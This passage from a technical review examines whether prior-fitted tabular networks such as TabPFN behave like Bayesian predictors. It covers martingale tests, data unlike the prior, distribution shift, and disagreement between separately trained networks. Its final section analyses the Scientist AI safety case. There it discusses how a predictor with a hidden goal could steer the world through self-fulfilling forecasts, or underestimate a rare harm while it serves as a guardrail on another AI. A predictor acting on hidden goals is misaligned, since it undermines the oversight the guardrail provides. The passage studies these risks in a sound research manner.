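| Probability of tails, heads, heads | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| Prediction after one head | 0.667 | 0.80 |
| Average prediction after one more self-generated flip | 0.667 | 0.82 |

In the last row, after one head, the squared rule generates another head with probability 0.8, which raises its predicted probability of heads to 0.9, or a tail with probability 0.2, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the prediction rises on average from 0.8 to 0.82 without any new real data.

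The squared rule fails both tests even though its predictions depend only on the counts, so ignoring the order of the context is not enough for exchangeability. PFNs such as TabPFN have an architecture that ignores the order of the context rows, which makes each prediction insensitive to order. The joint distribution defined by successive predictions may still not be exchangeable.

A coin-flip predictor is exchangeable, meaning it gives a sequence the same probability in any order, if its predictions don't depend on the order of the context and it has the martingale property at every context length. The martingale property makes "heads, then tails" as probable as "tails, then heads" after any context, and repeated swaps of neighboring flips can produce any order. By de Finetti's theorem, some prior over coins then reproduces all of the predictor's predictions. Falck and colleagues use the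 general version of this theorem: under mild conditions, a predictor is Bayesian for independent draws from an unknown task if and only if it is exchangeable.

These tests can't determine which prior a model uses. Ridge regression and dMMSE both pass them, and so does a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is Bayesian for a prior containing only a fair coin.

A Bayesian predictor's average prediction should stay the same after a flip it generates itself, and a fixed blend of two Bayesian predictors usually fails this test. Suppose a model gives equal weight to the counting rule and to a memorized coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Its first prediction is 0.70, but its average prediction after one self-generated flip is 0.73. To pass, the model would have to update the weights based on how well each predictor predicted the flip. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues,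 the weight depends on training time and list length, not on the context. A model halfway between memorizing and generalizing would therefore not be Bayesian within a context, even if its training was rational in their sense.

This difference matters most for new tasks. If a Bayesian model's prior included both the list of pretraining tasks and the normal distribution, a few examples from an unlisted task would usually shift most of the posterior weight to the normal distribution, unless the list had nearly all the prior weight. Transformers trained on few tasks instead kept following dMMSE, the Bayesian estimator whose prior includes only the listed tasks.

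### Language models in 2024

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In one experiment, each model received 50 coin flips and generated 25 or 100 more. The researchers checked whether later flips had the same average as earlier ones, and whether changes along the sequence were correlated with previous flips. They compared the results with the range expected from an exact Bayesian.

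Most models stayed within this range with 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 flips. Some drift is expected in long sequences because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would have a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences.

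The models had more trouble with numbers from a normal distribution. In the main test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with written patient records, each stating whether a patient had a symptom and a disease.

These models are now old, and their failures are less surprising than they may seem, because order carries information in most text and a good Bayesian model of text shouldn't treat every sequence as exchangeable. The results show that the models didn't treat the examples as independent draws from a single source, but the models could still be doing Bayesian inference with a prior in which the source changes over time.

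### Tests on prior-fitted networks

PFNs are better candidates because their pretraining data consist of independent rows from a single task. In *Position*, Müller and colleagues ran a small test on 100 datasets from a PFN's own prior. As the network added its own samples to the context, the average standard deviation of its predictions fell slightly for a few steps and then stabilized. They interpret the initial fall as a violation of the martingale property.

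That interpretation is doubtful if the figure averages the standard deviations of individual predictions. An exact Bayesian's predictions also become narrower on average as it adds self-generated samples, while their centers spread out. Only the average of the predictive distributions has to stay the same. For example, the counting rule is exactly Bayesian, but its standard deviation falls from 0.471 after one head to an average of 0.455 after one more self-generated flip.

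In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN on 100 rows with two features and a binary label. They had TabPFN generate up to 1,000 labels at each of ten fixed feature points and added up the average drift at each step. The totals should have leveled off but didn't clearly do so. But by the end, each step's drift was below the model's numerical precision, so rounding errors could explain the continued rise.

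In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) avoided this noise by training two small transformers on coin flips, where the drift can be calculated directly from the model's outputs. They tested for a weaker property than the martingale one. It allows small drifts as long as upward and downward drifts cancel over time. The two transformers, trained for 600 and 50,000 steps, were both consistent with this property, though the first had some remaining bias. Both failed a stricter condition that doesn't allow such cancellation. Fortini and colleagues didn't test the weaker property on TabPFN, because sampling noise had made an earlier test of a stricter one inconclusive.

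A method can satisfy the martingale property and still estimate uncertainty inaccurately. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) use a PFN only for the first prediction, then switch to an update formula that satisfies the property by construction. The spread of the resulting predictions measures uncertainty about quantities such as the true average label. Fortini and colleagues tested this method on simulated count data with 1,000 rows, and its 95% bands did not contain the whole true curve in any of 50 trials. They attribute this to the update formula.

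Ng and colleagues instead let TabPFN generate all the labels, despite the possible drift, and used the results to estimate the uncertainty of regression coefficients. Their 95% regions contained the true coefficients at least 90% of the time in all 16 linear regression settings. In classification, coverage fell as low as 78%.

### An exact Bayesian can fail the usual test

TabPFN's prior links features to labels, so a row's features are evidence about the task even before its label is known. Kobialka and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this evidence can make an exact Bayesian predictor drift in the usual test.

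Their prior with two cluster centers, from the section on tasks inside the prior, gives a simple example. The context has two class 0 rows at x = 0, and the exact probability of class 1 at x = 1 is 0.66. We draw a label from this prediction, add the labeled row at x = 1 to the context, and predict at x = 1 again. A label of 1 raises the exact prediction to 0.87, and a label of 0 lowers it to 0.55. The average, weighted by the probability of each label, is 0.76, so even the exact Bayesian prediction drifts by 0.10 in one step.

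The extra row causes the drift because the experimenter set its features to x = 1 instead of drawing them from the predictor's distribution. The predictor still treats a second row at x = 1 as evidence that one of the clusters is nearby. Kobialka and colleagues found substantial drift of this kind across 2,000 contexts, using exact calculations and no neural network.

Ng and colleagues' drift test has the same design, since they placed every new row at the point whose prediction they tracked. Some of TabPFN's drift could therefore come from applying its prior correctly. Drawing new features at random from the observed rows would average over these drifts, but the drifts may not cancel out.

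A valid test would draw each new row, including its features, given both the context and the tracked query. TabPFN can't generate such rows by itself because it predicts only labels. The simpler test remains valid for a PFN whose prior draws features independently of the labeling rule.

### What the tests could show on out-of-prior data

If the true task is outside the prior but the prior could have produced its data, the exact PPD still passes a valid test, however wrong it is. With the earlier two-coin prior, for example, the exact prediction after 100 flips of a fair coin is 0.600, and self-generated flips leave it unchanged on average. A pass is therefore consistent with the network following its prior, but doesn't show that its prediction is accurate.

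A failure would be more informative, because it would show that the network isn't computing the exact PPD, even if nobody can calculate that PPD. For example, some PFNs seem to copy the nearest label when the data are too improbable. Suppose such a network predicts a normal distribution around the nearest label, with variance s². If we draw a label from this prediction and add it to the context at the query point, the network's next prediction there centers on that draw. Averaged over draws, the next prediction has variance 2s² instead of s², so the network fails the test, though its predictions may still be better than the exact ones.

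When the data are impossible under the pretraining prior, the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) is undefined, so the network's predictions can't depart from it. Passing the test on many such contexts would suggest that the network behaves as if it had a broader prior. The test wouldn't identify that prior, and two networks could both pass while making different predictions.

Short sequences would be best for these tests. After 1,000 self-generated rows, a context that started with 100 real ones consists mostly of the network's own predictions, so researchers can learn little from it about how the network handles unfamiliar data. A small PFN trained on random lines would be a good place to start. Its features are independent of the slope, so the simple test is valid, and researchers can compare any drift with the network's actual distance from the PPD.

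## How do TabPFN and its successors behave on data unlike their prior?

TabPFN and its successors often predict well on tables that don't look much like their synthetic training data. They do worse when the target depends on very many features at once, when the query is far outside the range of the context, and often when the query comes from a different population than the context. Newer versions do better on benchmarks that include some of these cases, but the prior, architecture and model size all changed together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prior.

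### Five sources of error on real tasks

Real tables don't come from the random causal graphs that generate TabPFN's training data, so any of them could be outside the prior. Hülskamp and colleagues derived a formula for what this costs. They take the network's average loss on real tasks and subtract the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true task every time. If λ is the share of real tasks that the prior can express, the difference is

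excess loss = coverage + λ · (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) · off-support

- *Coverage* is the average divergence between a real task and the closest task in the prior's support. It compares only the labels given the features, so a table with unusual features but a familiar labeling rule adds nothing.
- *Amortization* is the familiar amortization error, still measured on data from the training prior.
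- *Context* is the loss that even the exact PPD incurs because a finite context leaves some doubt about the task.
- *Transport* corrects for the fact that real tasks are more or less common than in the prior. It is positive if the network does badly on the tasks that are more common in reality, and negative if it does well on them.
- *Off-support* covers tasks and table sizes to which the prior gives probability zero. It is the network's loss minus the loss of the closest task in the prior, so it is negative if the network predicts better than that task.

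For example, the earlier prior has two equally likely coins, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.6. In deployment, half of the coins are the 0.6 coin and half are fair, so λ is 0.5. An exact Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.45 on the first flip.

| Term | Value (nats) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.0102 | 1 | 0.0102 |
| Amortization | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Context | 0.0462 | 0.5 | 0.0231 |
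| Transport | −0.0010 | 0.5 | −0.0005 |
| Off-support | −0.0154 | 0.5 | −0.0077 |
| Total | | | 0.0251 |

The off-support term is negative because 0.45 is closer than 0.6 to the fair coin's 0.5. Hülskamp and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that a network generalizes beyond its prior, as the transformers of Raventós and Goddard did. But the predictor in this example is exactly Bayesian and only averages over two wrong coins. After 100 flips, half of them heads, its off-support term is close to zero. A clearly negative value after a long context would therefore be better evidence that a network does something its prior can't explain.

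The share λ is hard to apply to a benchmark. Under a prior of random slopes, for example, every individual slope has probability zero. Any finite list of test tasks then has λ = 0, even if all of them are typical of the prior, and the amortization error drops out of the formula. The formula suits a broad population of future tasks better than 50 particular datasets. Hülskamp and colleagues also write that measuring the coverage, transport and off-support terms for PFNs is still an open problem.

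### How far real tables are from synthetic ones

Size is the easiest difference to measure. TabICLv2's pretraining covers up to 100 features, 10 classes and about 48,000 context rows. Hülskamp and colleagues list the 38 classification datasets in TabArena, a standard benchmark. Eight of these exceed the limits, five in features and three in rows. They also picked 38 harder datasets from BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, for their unusual sizes or shifted test data. Of those, 33 exceed at least one limit, and the widest has 22,215 features.

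It is harder to tell whether a table of ordinary size resembles the prior. In *Mind the Gap?*, Davies, de Menezes e Silva Filho and Ajmeri (2026) compare the three kinds of data that developers use for pretraining: curated datasets from benchmark repositories, tables collected from the web, and synthetic tables. They note that little is known about how the three kinds relate. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) tests whether each benchmark task lies close to at least one synthetic task, using the spread of the synthetic tasks to decide what counts as close.

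According to Hülskamp and colleagues, attempts to use distances like these to predict how well a prior will work have had limited success so far. One likely reason is that coverage depends only on a table's labeling rule, which summary statistics describe less well than its columns. Tables with nearly identical columns can have very different labeling rules.

### Early probes of the first TabPFN

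Another approach is to give the network small, strange datasets and plot its predictions. McCarter (2025) did this with the first TabPFN in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, originally published as a blog post in 2024.

The simplest dataset had one feature and two examples, one class at −1 and the other at +1. The predicted probability had a small wiggle between the examples instead of rising steadily from one side to the other. The boundary between the classes was off center, and the network became less certain far from both points.

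These oddities mostly disappeared with *ensembling*, already an option in TabPFN. Ensembling runs the network several times with the features and class labels in different orders, sometimes also transforms the features, and averages the predictions. It had an even larger effect on datasets with two features and only one example per class. A single run divided the plane into scattered fragments, but with 32 runs and randomly placed examples, the regions closely resembled those of a nearest-neighbor rule.

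Some odd behavior had other causes. When McCarter copied both examples up to 64 times, the predictions didn't visibly change, as one would expect from attention that averages over examples. But when he copied only the example at −1, the network became more confident on both sides, including in the class he hadn't copied. The network also failed to pick up repeating patterns. When the classes alternated along the line, more repetitions made the pattern more obvious but pushed the predictions towards 50%.

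The network did better on real data far outside its intended use. One dataset had 57 tissue samples in three classes, with 22,283 gene measurements per sample. TabPFN was designed for at most 100 features, so each run used only a subset. It clearly beat a support vector machine and XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, and nearly matched logistic regression. The ranking was similar when the test samples came from a laboratory batch missing from the context. This is encouraging, but the dataset is tiny, and simple linear models usually do well on this kind of problem.

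On images, with every pixel as a feature, TabPFN was competitive when given very few examples but fell to last or second-last among the four methods when given up to 1,000.

McCarter later repeated the tests on TabPFN-2. Its curves on the one-feature datasets were bumpier than the first version's, so a newer model doesn't necessarily produce smoother curves on simple data. But it was more than 99% accurate on parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among the inputs is odd or even. The test used ten inputs and gave the model 127 examples, about an eighth of all combinations. TabPFN-2 can therefore do more than smooth over nearby examples, since changing any single input changes the label and copying the nearest example's label would usually give the wrong answer.

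### Extrapolation, jumps and rapid changes

*TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?*, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, reports the most detailed tests of this kind on a later model. They gave TabPFN-2 either 11 or 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and tested its predictions over the range −4.5 to 4.5.

Outside the range of the data, TabPFN-2's predictions stayed near the last observed value. For the curve y = x², it therefore predicts about 1 at x = 4.5, where the true value is about 20. The table shows how often its 95% intervals contained a new noisy observation when the context had 31 points, compared with a Gaussian process whose settings were fitted to the same data.

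| True function | TabPFN-2, inside the range | TabPFN-2, outside | Gaussian process, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 94% | 98% | 72% |
| Parabola | 94% | 68% | 8% |
| Step | 94% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TabPFN-2 partly made up for its poor extrapolation with wider intervals, which were on average 7 to 28 times as wide outside the training range as inside it, depending on the function. The extra width was enough for the line but not for the parabola.

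Flat predictions beyond the training data may partly reflect TabPFN-2's prior, which includes decision trees, and a decision tree is constant beyond its last split. These results therefore don't show that TabPFN-2 departs from its exact posterior predictive distribution. Newer versions may behave differently because their priors include extrapolation tasks.

Inside the range, the step caused TabPFN-2 little trouble. It did not overshoot near the jump, whereas the Gaussian process did, as smooth methods tend to do. A zigzag function was harder. With 11 points, TabPFN-2 missed the pattern and predicted a nearly constant value, but its intervals were realistically wide, at about 1.8, and covered 99% of new observations. The Gaussian process roughly followed the zigzag, but its intervals were only 0.4 wide and covered 71%. With 31 points, TabPFN-2's intervals narrowed to about 0.5 and still covered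 94%.

### An ordinary-looking task that TabPFN-2 gets wrong

Zhang, Tan and colleagues found TabPFN-2's clearest failure on linear regression, one of the simplest tasks in statistics. When the target was a linear function of 100 features with every coefficient equal to 1, TabPFN-2 was much less accurate than ordinary least squares, and more data did not help.

It did well on linear functions with few relevant features. With 100 features, of which at most ten mattered, it tended to predict better than LASSO, a method designed for this situation. But its accuracy declined as more features became relevant. At a moderate noise level with 500 examples, its estimates of the relevant coefficients, whose true value was 1, were off by an average of about 0.05 with ten relevant features and about 0.20 with 30. The corresponding errors for SCAD, another method for sparse problems, were about 0.01 and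 0.03.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues suspect that linear functions with many relevant features are rare in the prior, but they couldn't check because the roughly 130 million pretraining datasets aren't public. Their explanation fits the gradual decline, and a wrong prior would also explain why more data didn't help. The architecture is another possible cause, since Nagler found that it can stop the bias from shrinking even when the prior isn't the problem.

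The example also shows why out-of-prior tasks are hard to recognize in advance. A user could not tell from this table's size or the distribution of its features that the task lies outside the prior.

### More rows and features than in pretraining

Developers have dealt with size mainly by training on larger tables. Prior Labs gives these limits for its models.

| Model | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
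| TabPFN-1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN-2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

A network can often use more rows than its pretraining tables contained. Hülskamp and colleagues pretrained eight full-size TabICLv2 networks in three stages, the first with tables of at most 1,024 rows. They tested the networks after every stage on 170 real classification datasets. The later stages, with tables of up to 60,000 rows, reduced the average log loss by about 2.5% across all datasets and by 6.0% on those with more than 10,240 context rows. Part of this gain may come from longer training, so using tables more than ten times larger than those in the first stage probably increased the log loss only moderately.

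Very long contexts can also cause numerical failures that are unrelated to how realistic the prior's causal graphs are. TabICLv2 multiplies its attention scores by a learned factor that depends on the number of rows. When a table has more rows than those used in pretraining, this factor can keep growing until attention saturates and the computation overflows. Hülskamp and colleagues capped the factor in their version.

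TabPFN-3.5, the newest model, is still relatively weak on large tables. Prior Labs found that it ranks first overall on BeyondArena, but that conventional neural networks tuned and combined for each dataset did better on the large tables, even though these are within its supported range.

### When the query comes from a different population

The formula for deployment error assumes that the context and the query come from the same task. This assumption can fail when a hospital uses last year's patients as context for this year's, or when a bank expands to a new country. The formula's five terms don't include the errors caused by such shifts.

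A shift in the features alone is not always harmful. Zhang, Tan and colleagues ran a test in which five sixths of the context inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and five sixths of the query inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. The same labeling rule applied to both. For four of the five rules tested, TabPFN-2 beat a recent method designed for this problem, even though that method also received unlabeled inputs from the query distribution.

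They also resampled the test rows of two real datasets to create distribution shifts. On airfoil noise, TabPFN-2 had a mean squared error of 3.1 under one shift and 1.7 under another, compared with 11.6 and 3.6 for XGBoost. On concrete strength, it also had the lowest error under both shifts. In all these tests, however, the context included some examples from the region where most queries fell, which made the task much easier than extrapolation.

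Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) found more serious problems in a broader study, *When to Trust a PFN*. They tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 on 14 datasets with shifted test data. Seven were ordinary tables, and the other seven contained images or text that pretrained models had converted into numerical features. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the shifted data. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

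| Type of data | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tables | Adult Income −9.4, Diabetes −2.3, Credit Default 2.8, Folktables 3.1, Bank Marketing 4.4, UCI Heart 15.6, Covertype 83.5 |
| Images and text | Amazon Reviews 1.5, CelebA 4.5, CivilComments 7.4, Camelyon17 8.9, Waterbirds 11.6, CIFAR-10 12.4, PACS 27.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if the loss exceeds 4.8 points, a threshold they derived from their sample sizes. By this standard, half of the shifts were harmful, including five of the seven on images and text but only two of the seven on ordinary tables. They call the rest "benign", though a loss of 4.5 points can matter in practice.

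They describe such failures as silent, because the network returns predictions as usual, without warning. One of their baselines raises an alarm when the probabilities of the predicted classes look different from those on unshifted data. It detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 96% of the time, and the seventh 74% of the time. But it also raised an alarm on between 22% and 100% of the batches from the benign shifts. A change in confidence therefore shows that the data have shifted, but not whether the predictions have become worse.

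The study doesn't show that PFNs are more fragile than other methods, because it doesn't report how much accuracy a conventional model loses on the same shifts. Many models would struggle with data like these. But PFNs do have one specific reason to fail: their priors usually draw the context and the query from the same source.

### Training on drift

If that is the reason, adding shifts to the prior should help. Drift-Resilient TabPFN does this with synthetic data from causal models that change over time. On the 14 datasets, Nguyen and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points on the harmful shifts. Results on PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds became measurably worse, and none of the harmful shifts became benign.

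This is a fairly severe test, because many of these shifts don't involve gradual change over time. PACS, for instance, changes the style of the pictures from photographs to drawings. The result shows that training on one kind of shift doesn't automatically help with others, but it is weaker evidence on whether the adapted prior works for the drift it was designed for.

Prior Labs reports more favorable results for TabPFN-3.5, whose prior it tuned partly for grouped data. The BeyondArena benchmark includes *grouped* datasets, where the test rows come from a group missing from the context, such as a new hospital, and *temporal* datasets, where they come from a later period. TabPFN-3.5 improved on TabPFN-3 in both categories. Tuned conventional neural networks still beat it on the full benchmark, but it matched the best other method on datasets with up to 100,000 rows.

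Large tables are overrepresented among the temporal datasets, so some of the remaining gap may be due to table size. The comparison on grouped data also needs some caution, because Prior Labs gave its models the group identifier on some datasets, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure, and the confidence intervals are wide for the smaller categories.

### Do wider priors or real tables help?

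A wider prior can reduce the coverage error by bringing the closest supported task nearer to the real one. It can also increase the context error, because the network has to distinguish between more possibilities, so developers have to be selective about which kinds of dataset they add.

Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Mitra*, pretrained a model on a mixture of synthetic priors. They chose priors that were diverse, differed from each other, and worked well on real tables. Real data therefore influenced the model through the choice of priors, even though the pretraining tables were all synthetic. *RAD-TFM* automates part of this choice. It shifts the data generator towards datasets on which the model falls furthest short of the best achievable performance, and uses real tables from the target domain to keep the synthetic ones realistic.

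There is reasonably good evidence that better priors help on ordinary benchmarks. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) found that a prior with more realistic dependencies between columns led to better predictions, and that the resulting models represented structurally difficult tasks more clearly. The paper leaves targeted tests on shifted data to future work. TabPFN-3.5 improved on TabPFN-3 in every category of BeyondArena, but it is also twice as wide and encodes table cells differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prior alone. To isolate the effect of the prior, *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* trains the same architecture on each of several public priors and on priors built from real datasets.

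TabDPT is pretrained on real tables, while Real-TabPFN starts from a model pretrained on synthetic data and continues pretraining on a curated set of real tables. According to the overview *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, TabPFN-2.5 also uses continued pretraining on real tables.

*FTFM* (2026) describes one such procedure. In its later training stages, half of the tasks are synthetic and half come from real tables. To make a task from a real table, the program hides one column as the target and picks a random subset of the other columns as features, so one table can produce many tasks.

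This makes good use of scarce data, but the number of independent sources is still small. The developers started with 123 tables and removed 15 that overlapped with TabArena or BeyondArena, leaving 108. Without this step, benchmark results could improve just because the network had been trained on the test data. Any claim that real tables improve generalization needs a similar check.

Pretraining on real tables also doesn't by itself prepare a network for shifts between context and query. *FTFM* draws the rows of each task at random and then splits them into context and query, so both come from the same distribution. The network trains on realistic columns, but not on tasks where the query rows come from a new hospital or a later year. Developers could add such tasks by splitting real tables by group or date during pretraining.

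## Do separately trained models agree outside the prior, and what does that mean for safety?

Separately trained models can give very different answers outside their training distribution, because training doesn't determine the answer there. Prior-fitted networks (PFNs) also disagree on some predictions for data from their own prior, and this disagreement shrinks only slowly with more pretraining data or larger networks. These results weaken a safety argument that training an AI towards a single correct Bayesian answer leaves little room for hidden goals, but they don't show that any of these networks has goals.

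### One hundred networks trained on two inputs

If training determines an answer, networks that differ only in their random seed should agree on it. In 2024, Müller and colleagues tested this by training 100 small three-layer networks on a tiny problem, in which the input 0 belongs to class 0 and the input 1 to class 1. The networks were not transformers, and the test involved no in-context learning.

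All 100 networks did well on the two training inputs. Between 0 and 1, their predictions varied widely from seed to seed.

The networks became much more consistent when Müller and colleagues added normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the training inputs. With this noise, any point between 0 and 1 can occur in training, so Bayes' rule gives an exact probability of class 1 there, which rises from 0.7% at 0.45 to 99.3% at 0.55. Only about one training input in 32,000 falls between 0.4 and 0.6, so the noise probably helps mainly by narrowing the gap that each network has to fill in.

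The exact answer depends on the choice of noise. If class 1 inputs had twice as much noise as class 0 inputs, the boundary between the classes would move from 0.5 to about 0.35. Noise can make networks agree, but the answer they agree on reflects an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs come from.

### Disagreement between PFNs

Hülskamp and colleagues compared PFNs that had the same architecture and training settings but different seeds and separate pretraining datasets. They used two measures. The *disagreement rate* is the share of test rows on which two networks predict different classes. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average KL divergence of each network's prediction from the group's average prediction, so it also reflects differences in confidence that don't change the predicted class.

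On real tables, disagreement fell quickly as the number of pretraining datasets grew to about 10,000, then more slowly. Beyond that point, it fell from 9.1% to 7.6% for a small version of TabICLv2 and from 6.7% to 3.7% for a small version of TabPFN. The estimation error, which comes from having a finite number of pretraining datasets, fell 30- to 50-fold over the full range. All runs of a given model size had the same number of training steps, so runs with more datasets had more varied data but did not train longer.

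Larger networks disagreed somewhat less. The table shows the rates for groups of four TabICLv2-type networks, with contexts of up to 1,000 rows for the real tables.

| Parameters | Synthetic tables from the prior | Real tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 9.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 million | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| 7.5 million | – | 6.7% |
| 9 million | 8.2% | 5.9% |

If the trend on real tables continued, halving the disagreement would take about 180 times as many parameters. This is a rough extrapolation from small networks. The larger networks were also allowed more training steps, so size alone may help even less.

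The networks disagreed more often on synthetic tables from their own prior than on real ones, so tables falling outside the prior can't be the only cause of disagreement. These disagreement rates don't show which kind of table the networks handle better, because small differences between the networks change the predicted class more often when many rows lie near a decision boundary.

Hülskamp and colleagues tested eight full-size TabICLv2 networks, each with 27.5 million parameters, to see whether the networks disagree more outside the prior. They compared 30 datasets that they counted as within the prior's support with the 38 harder datasets described in the previous section.

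| Median over datasets | Within the support | Harder datasets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.0011 | 0.0043 | 0.00014 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.99% | 2.18% | 0.06 |

The networks' probabilities clearly differed more on the harder datasets. The evidence that they also chose different classes more often is weaker. These figures are medians for larger networks trained for much longer, so they aren't comparable with the averages in the previous table.

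Here, "within the support" means only that a dataset stays within the pretraining limits given in the previous section and has randomly chosen test rows. A dataset can meet both conditions and still have a labeling rule that the prior can't generate. The harder datasets may also contain more borderline cases, which would raise disagreement even if the prior covered those datasets. The comparison shows that disagreement is higher on datasets unlike those in pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from being outside the prior.

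### Why averaging helps, and why agreement isn't proof

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the error that comes from their differences. Let p be the correct distribution for a label, q₁ to q_K the networks' predictions, and q̄ their average. Then

average of KL(p ‖ q_k) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + Δ

where Δ is never negative, and is zero only if the networks agree on every label that can occur. So the average prediction is always at least as good as the typical network, measured by expected log loss. This holds for any p, inside or outside the prior.

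Suppose the correct probability of a label is 0.7, and two networks predict 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the truth are 0.022 and 0.154 nats, which average 0.088. The average prediction is 0.75, with a divergence of only 0.006. But if both networks predict 0.2, they agree perfectly and are both badly wrong, and averaging leaves the divergence at 0.58.

Disagreement therefore reveals only the part of the error that differs between networks. Detecting a shared error requires a reference answer. Shared errors can come from the architecture, as with the PFN that couldn't count coin flips, or from a prior that leaves out the true task, as with the two-coin prior and the fair coin.

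Averaging the networks' predictions gives a modest but reliable benefit. The ensemble of eight full-size networks beat its average member on all 38 classification datasets in TabArena. On a larger collection of 170 datasets, its log loss was about 0.8% lower than its average member's after each of three training stages. Every member improved with more training, but the gap stayed about the same, so the networks did not converge on the same predictions.

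### The argument from a unique answer

The safety argument concerns a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. Scientist AI would only explain observations and estimate probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a *guardrail* that blocks another AI's actions if they seem too likely to cause harm.

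One part of the system would generate theories about the world, weighted by their Bayesian posterior probability. The other, a neural network called the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over those theories. It would learn largely from synthetic data, much like a PFN, but the data would come from the system's own theories instead of a prior written by its developers.

A system that only answers questions could still influence the world through its answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail might lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a reassuring forecast might also come true. If several answers satisfied the training objective equally well, a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues write that this would introduce "degrees of freedom" to influence the world. The training objective for their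 proposed Scientist AI is meant to have a single solution, the Bayesian posterior, and they expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it. They conclude that Scientist AI would become safer with more compute, while they see current systems becoming less safe.

They claim only that uniqueness "reduces the chance of unintended agentic behavior", not that it rules out hidden goals. Uniqueness is one of several safeguards. The training objective would not depend on the effects of the system's answers, and the system would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

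The paper also discusses several limits of the argument:

- If the premise of a question has probability zero, any answer satisfies the objective. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting such questions, as well as those whose premises are extremely improbable.
- With finite compute, the network may miss good theories or get their details wrong, "leaving room for unexpected behavior". The proposed remedy is to use confidence intervals and cautious thresholds.
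- The posterior itself could include theories with hidden agendas. Bengio and colleagues expect these to be rare because they take more bits to describe, and ten extra bits make a theory about a thousand times less probable under the prior. They add that this threat needs more research.

### The 2026 safety case

LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI, has since published a more formal argument. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the aim as a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". Its announcement of the argument, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes an AI built to make honest predictions without such goals.

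The formal claim is weaker and conditional. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the training objective to have a unique solution, meaning that the loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question in a fixed collection. They also assume, rather than prove, that with enough training the predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all questions it receives in use. They leave corrections for finite compute outside the paper's scope.

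The uniqueness requirement can be met in principle because the questions are separate true-or-false statements. There are at most countably many of them, so each can have a positive weight in the objective. PFNs with continuous inputs can't give every input a positive weight, because each exact input has probability zero.

However, even if only one predictor achieves zero loss, predictors with a loss slightly above zero can still disagree widely on some questions. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of the divergences on all questions, and a question about a rare kind of harm has a weight of one in a trillion. If the correct probability of harm is 0.5 and the predictor answers 0.001, the loss rises by less than three trillionths of a nat. In practice, this increase would be too small to detect in training.

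The safety case therefore doesn't rely on reaching zero loss. It asks how likely training is to produce a *dangerous* predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even behind the guardrail. The main result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, before training favors some predictors over others, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

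Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, such as repeatedly underestimating the risk of steps in the same plan. They argue that C is small because of *consequence-invariance*, meaning that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* offers this condition in response to "a deeper worry", that a predictor could be accurate and still have hidden goals. So the newer argument depends less on uniqueness and more on how training selects among imperfect predictors.

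The treatment of self-fulfilling forecasts has also become more precise. The predictor would estimate what happens if the system announces a particular forecast, a question with one Bayesian answer. If several forecasts would come true once announced, a separate program outside the neural network would choose among them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

### How the evidence bears on the argument

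The results on PFNs support the concern about zero-probability questions. In the experiment with 100 networks, the input 0.5 had probability zero in the noiseless training data, a case the 2025 paper acknowledges. But the results also point to a wider problem, because a question can have a well-defined Bayesian answer that is never tested during training, like the prediction at x = 10 in the first section's example of random lines. Checking that a question is consistent wouldn't detect this problem.

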